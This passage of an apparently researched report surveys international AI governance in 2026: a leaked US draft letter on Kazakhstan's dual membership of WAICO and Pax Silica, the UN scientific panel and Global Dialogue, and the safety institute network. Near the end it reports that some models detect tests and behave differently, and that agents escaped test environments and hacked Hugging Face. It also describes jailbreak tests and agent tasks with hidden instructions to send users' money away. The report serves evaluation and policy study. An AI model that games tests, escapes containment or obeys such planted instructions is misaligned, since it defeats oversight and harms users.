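The wording also leaves room for argument. Read literally, it covers only initiatives that are duplicative and whose expectations conflict with American ones, and Kazakhstan could deny that WAICO meets either condition. It could also say that it is not yet a member, since the agreement had not entered into force and there are no reports that Kazakhstan has ratified it. A letter that named WAICO and mentioned signatures would have ruled out these arguments, but it would also have caused an open quarrel with Beijing.

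Reuters could not establish when Washington meant to send the undated draft or whether officials might change it first. The State Department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". On 17 August, *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026) still described the letter as unsent. As of 21 August, according to The Times of Central Asia, the State Department had not publicly adopted the letter's position. On 9 September, *Experts* (Kemelova, 2026) repeated that Washington had not decided whether or when to send it. No later report has established whether officials sent, rewrote or abandoned it.

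The leak may still have achieved part of the letter's purpose. Thirty-five governments now know what at least some American officials think, and the State Department has not had to enforce anything. An official was willing to explain the draft to Reuters, which suggests that some people in Washington did not mind the publicity, but does not show that anyone leaked the document on purpose.

### What followed the leak

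Kazakhstan's embassy in Washington did not answer Reuters' request for comment, and Astana does not appear to have responded publicly to the draft since. Kazakhstan has stayed in both groups. In mid-September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* still described it as the only country in both, as did RUSI on 22 October.

American business in Kazakhstan also continued. On 2 October, seven weeks after the leak, Kazakhtelecom and a Firebird company signed an initial agreement to build a data centre. If Washington had wanted to punish Kazakhstan quickly, discouraging that deal would have been an obvious way to do it.

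China's embassy in Washington said that politicising trade and technology "will only stifle global AI advances". Beijing could keep its response mild because no signatory had withdrawn from WAICO.

Paraguay became Pax Silica's 26th signatory on 23 October, according to IANS's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026). Paraguay and the United States plan to explore using Paraguay's minerals and hydropower for AI. The leak therefore did not deter every country, but Paraguay gave up very little by joining an American group because it has diplomatic relations with Taiwan instead of Beijing.

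WAICO, by contrast, apparently gained no signatories between mid-August and early November. The leak may have deterred governments, or the willing ones may have already signed. No government has publicly said that it stayed out because of the letter.

Kazakhstan was also missing from the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, which ten Pax Silica members signed at what Bureaucracy Times calls a "Founders Retreat". Fifteen other signatories of the original declaration were too, including Germany, Norway and the Philippines, so Kazakhstan's absence is not evidence of a penalty. It would start to suggest one if Washington admitted most of the others but not Kazakhstan.

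### How far the memberships overlap

Few WAICO signatories belong to the American groups or the older Western-led ones. The table compares the 37 named signatories of the Shanghai agreement with the members of four other groups.

| Other group or treaty | WAICO signatories in it | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 1 | Kazakhstan |
| AI Opportunity Statement | At least 1 | Kazakhstan |
| OECD's Global Partnership on AI | At least 3 | Brazil, Senegal, Serbia |
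| Council of Europe AI treaty | 1 | Georgia |

The Pax Silica figure is reliable. The Italian Foreign Ministry announced that Italy joined in July, and with Paraguay that makes 25 known signatories. RUSI's count rules out the remaining one. The figure for the AI Opportunity Statement is a minimum, because press accounts name few of the states that signed it without joining Pax Silica. Reuters established that South Africa was not among those states.

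At least five of the 37 also have ties to another camp, but only Kazakhstan has ties to a group that the United States founded to compete with China. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belonged to the OECD partnership years before WAICO existed. Pax Silica overlaps much more with the older bodies. At least 18 of its member countries are in the OECD partnership, and six of its signatories, including the United States and the EU, have signed the Council of Europe treaty.

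Georgia's double signature has had less attention than Kazakhstan's. Georgia signed the Council of Europe treaty, which commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, on 5 September 2024, the same day as the United States and Britain, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. In November 2024, the Georgian government suspended its talks on joining the EU, and on 31 July 2026 it signed the Shanghai agreement. The two signatures may therefore reflect a change of direction more than an attempt to balance between the two camps.

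A state can remain a signatory to contradictory texts for a long time if it never has to carry them out. Neither text binds Georgia yet. By June 2026 the EU was the only signatory to have ratified the Council of Europe treaty.

### Do the two sets of commitments conflict?

The American demand depends on three claims: that the two groups' commitments conflict, that a country in both would leak something valuable, and that making countries choose would bring more of them to the American side. The first claim is weak on paper, because Pax Silica is mainly about supply chains and protecting technology, while WAICO is mainly about training and cooperation. For example, a government can send officials to a course in Shanghai and still screen Chinese investment in its ports.

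The two groups also overlap little. The AI Opportunity Statement comes closer to competing with WAICO, since its signatories plan to explore exporting AI together and WAICO's matching platform will probably help Chinese companies sell theirs. But agreeing to explore joint exports does not commit a country to buying only American products.

Conflicts could still arise in practice. Suppose a Chinese company that Kazakhstan found through WAICO's platform offered to run the network at Ekibastuz, where the American chips will be. Kazakhstan would then have to choose between a cheap supplier and its promise to protect sensitive infrastructure. The Times of Central Asia therefore says the important question is what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO and whether that affects particular Pax Silica projects. But the company could make the same offer even if WAICO did not exist.

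Washington's partners have also contradicted American policy more openly. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. The US administration opposes new global bodies for AI. The Netherlands, whose government published the call, and the EU had both signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June. If conflicting expectations were the real test, that call would be a clearer failure than anything Kazakhstan did in Shanghai. The draft letter is easier to explain by who founded WAICO.

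The US official's argument is about trust rather than the text of the commitments. In this view, a government that helps China launch a rival project has shown which side it might take in a crisis. The argument has some merit, especially after Tokayev's prominent role in Shanghai, but a government reveals little about its loyalties by signing something that requires almost no sacrifice.

The letter would also change the terms partners agreed to. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* argues that Pax Silica's non-binding status is "precisely the gap the letter is trying to close". European governments joined understanding that the declaration did not bind them. They have not yet accepted an exclusive commitment, though they might.

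### What could double membership leak?

A country in both groups is a risk only if it receives something valuable through Pax Silica and WAICO makes it easier or more tempting to pass that on. The original declaration gives members very little to pass on, since the main benefit Reuters mentions is access to joint investments.

Chips are much more valuable. Someone could smuggle them out of Kazakhstan, or a data centre there could rent computing time to a Chinese company that is not allowed to buy them. The Next Web reported in August that the US Commerce Department was examining how China gets this kind of remote access. The danger comes from the chips and from whoever runs the data centre, so it would be just as great if Kazakhstan left WAICO, and it also exists in countries that never joined.

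Controlling the chips directly is better protection, and Washington already does this through export licences. The Abu Dhabi company G42 has proposed a system that would go further. According to Middle East AI News, it would replace periodic audits with cryptographic tracking that continuously shows where American chips are, who controls them and whether they are being used as authorised. G42 offered it as a model for other Pax Silica partners. If such a system works, American officials will learn far more from it about a data centre in Ekibastuz than they could from Kazakhstan's list of memberships. But the proposal needs independent testing, because G42 hopes to keep buying American chips.

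A different worry is that in a crisis Beijing might press Kazakhstan to withhold uranium or gallium from American buyers. The Next Web calls a supplier that hedges between the blocs "the exact scenario Pax Silica exists to prevent", because China has already used its own near-monopolies as a weapon. But Beijing's means of pressure would be trade, transport routes and a long shared border, all of which it would have whether or not Kazakhstan had a seat in Shanghai.

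The leakage argument is strongest for information, and it may become stronger. The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration plan to cooperate on technology security, and Bureaucracy Times notes that the declaration also covers economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers. A government that took part in these discussions would learn where its partners' supply chains are weakest, and the United States would have good reason to keep that information from any government it did not fully trust.

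Washington can keep the most sensitive work among a smaller group, such as the ten San Francisco signatories, without expelling anyone from the wider one. Kazakhstan could then stay in the wider group and cooperate on minerals and data centres. An exclusivity rule would cut off that useful cooperation as well.

### Would a forced choice win states or lose them?

If Washington sent the letter unchanged and enforced it, Kazakhstan would be the only Pax Silica member immediately affected. If Kazakhstan left WAICO, China would lose one of 38 founding members and some prestige, and the United States would keep a partner it already had. If Kazakhstan left Pax Silica instead, the United States would lose the group's only Central Asian member and have more difficulty securing the minerals it wanted in the first place. American reactor operators could still buy Kazakh uranium, since those contracts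 do not depend on Pax Silica.

Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist quoted by Haidar, thinks Kazakhstan is unlikely to give up AI cooperation with China. Karazhanov says much would depend on how hard Washington pushed and whether it made technological alignment a condition of the wider partnership. A threat to withhold chip licences would be far more serious than a threat to withdraw summit invitations. Withholding the licences would also hurt an American developer with a $10 billion project.

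An exclusivity rule would apply to future members too. WAICO's members already include Indonesia, the world's largest nickel producer; Malaysia, a major centre for packaging and testing chips; and Brazil and Vietnam, which both have large rare-earth deposits. Any of them would be useful in a group concerned with supply chains. Each would have to leave a Chinese organisation before it could sign a non-binding American declaration, and most would probably not sign.

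Supporters of the letter would say that it is meant to deter other countries from following Kazakhstan's example, and this is the best argument for it. WAICO remains open to any state, and a government that wants American chips might hesitate to join if it knew that doing so would have consequences. The United States failed to keep its allies out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015, but it had little to withhold from them then, whereas it now controls exports that many governments badly want.

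But the governments most open to this pressure had mostly stayed out of WAICO already. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates did not sign in July, when nobody outside Washington knew of any letter, and Japan was never likely to sign. A formal warning would make these governments slightly more cautious, but it would also give critics at home something new to complain about. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) includes a picture of Filipinos protesting against Pax Silica outside the American embassy in Manila on 13 August, the day before Reuters reported the draft.

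Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology quoted by The Next Web, made a broader objection within hours of the report. Ma said the world sees the United States using supply chains and controlled access as weapons while China promotes open technology. Alliances are not permanent, and governments that Washington pushes into a choice today may choose differently when their interests change. Ma's description is too favorable to China, which has restricted mineral exports and is considering limits on its own models. But it may still describe how the letter would look to countries that want to buy from both.

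If American pressure grows, Kazakhstan could quietly satisfy Washington by not ratifying the WAICO agreement. The requirement to give at least a year's notice before withdrawing applies only to members. Kazakhstan could leave the agreement unratified in parliament, pay no contributions and cast no votes, and still appear on China's list of founding members.

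## The United Nations panel and dialogue

At the United Nations, Kazakhstan does not have to choose between China and the United States, because all three are already members. In August 2025 the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, set up two AI bodies: a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can make binding rules. China has supported both. The United States let the founding resolution pass and later voted against appointing the panel, but it sent an official to the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026.

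### An expert panel that reports but does not recommend

In September 2024, UN members agreed in principle on both bodies, as part of a technology agreement called the Global Digital Compact. Spain and Costa Rica then led the talks on the details, which the UN General Assembly set out in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The panel's members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. The Secretary-General holds an open call, considers nominations from governments and others, and recommends a list of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China, which lead the field, can have at most two each. UN staff cannot serve. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the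 Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates, or about 65 for each seat.

Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not bar people who have such interests, make them step aside when the panel discusses their employer's products, or require the panel to publish the disclosures. Some members come from the AI industry. A stricter rule would have excluded many of the people who know the most advanced systems best, but under this one outsiders must largely trust that members are impartial.

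The panel produces one summary report each year, and shorter briefs on particular topics when it sees a need. It reviews existing research on civilian AI and has no power to demand data from companies. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may report that developers cannot reliably control a system but may not propose a limit on building it.

Neither body has a budget of its own. The Secretary-General has to support them from existing resources, and states, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions if these are made public. An AI company could therefore help fund the panel, much as it could help fund WAICO.

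### The vote to appoint the panel

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025 without a vote, which shows only that no state asked for one. The United States was willing to object alone at the same meeting. It cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

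The United States had changed its approach by 12 February 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the 40 panel members António Guterres had recommended. The American delegate demanded a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, she called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the organisation to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, whom it linked to a state-owned bank.

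American allies in Europe and Asia voted with Russia and China to approve the panel, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Australia, Israel and South Korea, all founders of the American supply-chain group Pax Silica, joined an EU statement welcoming the panel. Britain, another founder, urged the panel's members to publish their rules for writing reports and handling disagreements. These four governments evidently saw no reason to follow Washington on the panel. Paraguay, which voted with the United States, joined Pax Silica eight months later.

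While the United States was contesting whether the panel should exist, China's delegate asked it to treat capacity building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development.

### What the Dialogue may produce

Every UN member may attend the Global Dialogue, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups. It meets once a year for up to two days, alongside an existing UN event. The location alternates between Geneva and New York. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The agenda covers seven subjects, including safe systems, gaps in capacity, human rights, open-source models and the compatibility of national rules.

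After each session the co-chairs write a summary, which governments do not have to approve. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when members may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The resolution does not provide for a treaty or for any check on what governments do afterwards.

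The United States objected even to this. In September 2025, the day before a launch meeting for the Dialogue in New York, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts at "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Dialogue has no such powers, so Washington was objecting mainly to what it might become. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* notes that Kratsios also dismissed concern about existential risk as an "ideological fixation".

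### The first session in Geneva

The first Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives the attendance as more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. The EU figure for participants may count registrations, which a UN official put at more than 4,000 during the opening. Guterres spoke from the podium of "193 nations", more than either source reports. Even 163 countries is over four times as many as have signed the Shanghai agreement.

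The clearest disagreement was over priorities. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions in six months of consultations. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The opening plenary speeches, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, show the same emphasis on capacity building. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, called AI "first and foremost a development issue". It wanted capacity building to become a permanent part of international cooperation, with new voluntary funding.

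Governments also differed over how firm any rules should be. The prime minister of Eswatini said voluntary principles were not enough and asked for rules that auditors could check and courts or regulators could enforce. Cambodia's minister wanted governance that would enable AI's potential, "not constrain it", with companies as partners. Governments also disagreed, though less openly, about whose cooperation mattered. Estonia's president spoke of shared standards among "democratic partners", while China's industry minister said all countries had an equal right to develop AI, whatever their social system.

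The United States kept a low profile. Its speaker, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. A State Department official had explained the policy in June, as reported in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The position in that headline leaves some room for governments to share information about accidents and misuse, as long as the results don't become global standards.

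China sent its industry minister and made a broader case. The minister called the UN the "primary channel" for governing AI, promised more help for the Global South and said that Chinese open-source models had made AI much cheaper to adopt. The same day, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). The draft American letter that leaked in August made this argument considerably more persuasive.

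Secretary-General Guterres used the session to promote his own proposals, which the Dialogue did not have to adopt. He asked companies to sign a child safety pledge, under which they would test any system that children can reach and obtain independent oversight before releasing it. He also called for common ways to test the most advanced systems. More than 20 states had nominated centres for a UN-backed training network, and Guterres said he would soon propose a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power in poorer countries. Private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, and he called public spending on AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison.

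The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, released an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces its four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh the risks and build real capacity;
- deep divides in computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment;
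- governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system;
- no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

A government could accept all four points without changing anything it does. The first two are close to what developing countries and China had asked for, and the third reflects European priorities. The fourth supports a role for the UN, but the United States did not have to endorse it because governments never negotiated the text. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, had asked for financing and measurable progress, which a co-chairs' summary cannot provide.

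### What the panel found

The panel presented its preliminary report on the first morning. Its members, working in seven groups, had about six weeks to write it. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

Its most worrying findings concern control. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, according to Tanner and colleagues' summary, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. Bengio told the Dialogue that there were still no technical guarantees that AI would follow human instructions or laws. Some advanced models can detect tests and behave differently during them, which makes the tests less informative. Independent experts also depend on developers' goodwill for access. In some studies, attacks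 on coding agents already in use succeeded up to 84% of the time.

The report also finds that few countries control AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10% or so.

The panel was cautious about AI's effect on jobs. Some American data show employment falling among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel also found that access to AI does little for development without the institutions to use it. AI helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, but this prevented blindness only because a network of clinics could treat the patients it identified. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation rendered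 "smallpox" as "syphilis".

The members worked by consensus, and Ressa described the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A report that 40 people from different countries and professions can all accept is bound to leave out some of the more alarming possibilities, but it is also harder for governments to dismiss. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, covers many of the same dangers, so the UN panel's main advantage may be that 117 governments voted to appoint it.

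Both camps in Geneva found support in the report. The Group of 77 said it confirmed what developing countries had long argued about concentration and inequality. The EU's representative stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. At a private meeting of experts later that month, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some participants thought the report had moved the UN's attention beyond capacity building to safety and security, while others found the discussion too abstract.

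Two days after the presentation, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence. The criticism is hard to answer because the resolution lets the panel decide much of how the disclosure rules are used.

The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought it would politicise the evidence, but the speakers did not always separate evidence from advice. Bengio, giving a personal opinion, called the current path "seriously dangerous" and said member states needed to "wake up". The Indian member who presented the security findings called for coordinated international standards, the kind of measure the United States rejects. The Chinese member who presented the governance findings cited China's cooperation with the UN as an example of helping developing countries. If remarks like these appear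 in the annual reports, critics in Washington will have a stronger case.

The panel has since shown that it can work quickly. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the panel published a brief as the Assembly opened in September, about two months after the incident it covered. The brief described how autonomous agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Governments would otherwise have had to wait for the panel's next annual report, in 2027.

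### Membership without joining

WAICO membership is open, but a state still has to sign, ratify and pay. UN members can already take part in the Dialogue without a further signature or fee. The UN therefore has no growing list of founders to announce, and the number of countries attending is weak evidence of their commitment. The best evidence of support is how governments vote, whom they send and what they offer to do.

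Universal membership also means that opponents can still take part. The United States voted against the UN panel but can question its co-chairs in the Assembly, attend the Dialogue and join the talks on common understandings. A government that dislikes the Shanghai agreement can ignore it, which makes it easier for the remaining members to agree. Joris de Mooij argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that the inclusiveness that makes the UN process legitimate also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

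Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea were appointed in October to co-chair the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* session on 3 and 4 May 2027. Governments' interest in AI has grown. It came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. But when the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of the most advanced AI that same month, Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and China took the opposite position.

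According to the Carnegie Endowment, a second obstacle is that private companies hold most AI capabilities, which would also be a problem for an IAEA for AI. Companies can speak at the Dialogue, but they are not parties to anything it produces.

The United States could also weaken the process without winning a vote. It has cut funding to international organisations, and the panel and the Dialogue depend on whatever resources the UN can spare. Their future after the 2027 review is also uncertain, although a majority like the one that appointed the panel would be more than enough to keep them.

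### WAICO as a partner or a bloc

WAICO's agreement commits it to promoting convergence with the UN's process. Two weeks after Guterres attended the signing, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said that Beijing would consult other countries on major questions of AI governance through the UN, China Daily (2026) reported. On 20 and 21 August, the Chinese Foreign Ministry and the UN held a conference on AI and human development in Xi'an, where the UN's Deputy Secretary-General, Amina Mohammed, spoke (People's Daily, *China, UN co-host dialogue on AI, human development*, 2026). UN officials clearly regard China as a partner, but their attendance does not commit the member states, which have made no commitment to WAICO through resolution 79/325.

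WAICO could complement the UN bodies by training officials and supplying computing power. Most developing countries asked for both in Geneva, and a panel that writes reports and a two-day meeting cannot provide them. But Guterres is planning a training network and a fund for the same purposes. The two efforts might share the work or compete for the same donors, and China would be free to put its money into the one where it has more influence.

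Critics expect WAICO to give China a group of states that come to UN meetings with prepared positions. China was organising support on AI at the UN well before WAICO existed. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese text on international cooperation in AI capacity building. It had American support and passed without a vote, as had an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI a little over three months earlier. China and Zambia then launched a Group of Friends, an informal coalition of UN members, to promote capacity building.

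Zambia, which signed the Shanghai agreement ten days later, read the group's statement in Geneva. Parts of it closely matched Chinese policy. The group asserted every country's equal right to develop AI, defended "technological sovereignty" and said that developers should obey the laws of the countries where people use their products. It also urged states not to take unilateral economic measures that break international law. Developing countries have long used such language about sanctions, but it also fits China's complaints about American chip controls.

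China Daily's *China speaks for over 70 countries on promoting accessibility through AI* (2025) reports that a Chinese diplomat delivered a joint statement on AI and accessibility on behalf of more than 70 countries at the Human Rights Council in July 2025, three weeks before Li Qiang proposed WAICO. That is nearly twice the number of WAICO's signatories. The statement is good evidence that China can organise a coalition at the UN, but it also suggests that China does not need WAICO to do so.

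The Geneva speeches do not show a WAICO bloc either. Ten countries that signed the Shanghai agreement later that month spoke on their own behalf on the first morning, and none of them, including China, mentioned the organisation. They also wanted different things. Georgia's president called for a "robust international legal architecture" and warned of a "new digital tyranny", while Cambodia preferred light rules. Algeria called the UN the most legitimate platform and hoped for a global agreement. Most of the ten asked for help with capacity, but so did Botswana, Costa Rica and Guatemala, which have not signed.

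WAICO could still become useful to China at the UN, in drafting texts rather than in votes. The Dialogue works by consultation, and a group that brings an agreed text has an advantage over governments that have not written one. Many small countries have only a few diplomats in New York to follow every subject, and a secretariat in Shanghai could supply them with briefings and wording. WAICO cannot do this yet because it has no Council or known staff. The UN panel's present mandate forbids it to prescribe anything, so the Assembly would have to give it a new one before it could draft the kind of legal instrument that Magliveras has in mind.

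For now, American policy probably gives China more room than WAICO does. CSIS observes that Kratsios has tried to minimise the role of international bodies rather than lead them. A government has less say over the wording if it sends an adviser to make a short speech than if it sends a minister and organises a coalition.

Partners of the United States have been more active. El Salvador co-chaired the first Dialogue less than two weeks after joining Pax Silica. It is the only signatory missing from the earlier lists. South Korea, a founder of Pax Silica, will help lead the talks on common understandings in 2027. China will therefore have to negotiate the text with a co-chair from an American ally, even if the United States does not take an active part.

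## Older Western-led bodies: the OECD partnership, the safety institute network and the Council of Europe treaty

Three international AI bodies led mainly by rich democracies are older than WAICO and the UN panel. The Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020 and now part of the OECD, has 44 member countries and works from non-binding principles. A network of government institutes that test AI has ten members. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Twenty states and the European Union have signed it, but only the EU has ratified it, so it is not yet in force.

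### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France proposed the partnership in 2018 and launched it in June 2020 with 13 other founding members. They wanted officials, researchers and companies to work together on practical projects. The United States hesitated before joining. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, justified joining partly as a way to counter China's use of AI against civil liberties. But the partnership was never purely Western, since its founders included India, Mexico and Singapore.

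The OECD hosted the partnership's secretariat while running a separate AI programme with many of the same governments. In July 2024 the members ended this duplication by merging the two under the partnership's name. All 38 OECD countries now belong. Sixteen of them, including Norway, Switzerland and Chile, had not joined before.

To join the partnership, a country outside the OECD has to support the OECD AI Principles and win the existing members' approval. The partnership is therefore a club in the sense used earlier, although most governments could support the principles fairly easily. *India GPAI Student Community Launched*, from the Commonwealth education agency CEMCA, mentions 44 member countries, which leaves only six from outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. All six had joined before the merger.

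The OECD adopted the principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024, as Magliveras notes. Five of them set standards for AI, which should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, and be robust and secure. People should be able to understand and challenge its results, and those who build or run it should be accountable. Five more are policy recommendations for governments, covering areas such as research funding, training for workers and international cooperation.

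These principles are an OECD recommendation, which has no legal force. A government that ignores it may face awkward questions from other members, but no penalty. The wording is also broad enough to cover very different policies. One country could ban police use of facial recognition and another could allow it widely, and both could say they respect human rights.

The principles spread more easily because adopting them required so little. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted them, the leaders of the G20 welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the same text. The G20 includes China, Russia, India and South Africa. China has therefore accepted much of the content without belonging to the organisation that maintains it, and its disagreement with the OECD is mainly about which countries get to take part.

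The partnership produces research and tools. It has three expert centres, in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo, which CEMCA says develop practical tools for responsible AI. OECD staff also keep public databases of national AI policies and AI incidents. Since 2025 they have collected reports from companies on how they follow a voluntary G7 code of conduct for advanced AI.

Ministers meet as the partnership's council. According to the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026), India's electronics and IT ministry hosted the 20 February 2026 session, and ministers from Singapore and South Korea co-chaired it. The co-chairs then issued a summary statement, and the UN Dialogue in Geneva produced the same kind of document five months later.

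### The network of safety institutes

The safety institute network grew out of an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. The British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists the same ten.

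The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is based on a mission statement rather than a treaty. In that statement, its members promised to work towards "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance" and to involve countries at all stages of development. The founders chose one another, and no other government has a right to join. A new member would presumably need an institute that can run or check tests, but even that may not be enough, because India announced an institute in January 2025 and is not among the ten members.

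In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members changed the network's name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The British government attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics probably mattered too, because two of the leading members had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. Earlier that year Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration had turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

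The new name describes the work fairly well, since the members mostly study how to test AI systems and do not rule on whether a system is safe enough to release. After San Diego, they published areas of agreement and open questions about evaluation, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* introduces. They have since added a document on best practice.

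### What the joint tests found

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test just before the San Francisco meeting. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls it a "proof-of-concept". The institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and found that small differences in method could change the results. This matters for any future agreement on AI safety, because if two governments get different results for the same model, its developer can cite whichever it prefers.

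In the second test, the institutes examined whether a model's safeguards still work when people do not write in English. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), they translated 699 English prompts into up to nine other languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi, Telugu and Mandarin. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Singapore's institute ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged the answers, and native speakers then checked its judgements.

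Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, including some with more training data, such as Mandarin and Japanese, but both models stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest of the five categories and protection of intellectual property the strongest. In Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages, a model sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions anyway. The judging model was useful for a first pass but could not replace people in borderline cases.

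Vij and colleagues call these findings indicative, and their caution is justified because the results come from a single run in each language and few people checked the answers. Some translations were also too literal, for instance keeping English names in foreign-language sentences. The report names the two models but does not disclose which one produced which results. A ministry in Nairobi could learn that Kiswahili safeguards need attention, but not which model to avoid.

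The third test dealt with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. In the first strand, the institutes gave two agents 158 tasks, split evenly between fraud and leaks, in English and eight other languages.

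Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and an agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file the agent had to read that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent failed if it obeyed any part of the instruction or if it refused the harmless request. The second condition prevented an agent that refused everything from getting a perfect score. In a third group, the user's request was careless, for example asking the agent to publish several posts, one of which contained a password.

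The agents used simulated tools, so no real money or data was at risk, but the test was less realistic. Seah and colleagues focus less on the scores than on lessons about method, such as how much of a tool's code to translate. The institutes used two judging models, up from one in the second test.

The United States helped to lead the first test, but it was the only one of the ten members that did not take part in the second and third. CAISI remains in the network and hosted the San Diego meeting. According to NIST (2026), the US standards agency that includes CAISI, the preliminary consensus reached there reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guidance on automated tests. The United States seems to value the network more for spreading its testing methods than for testing models jointly.

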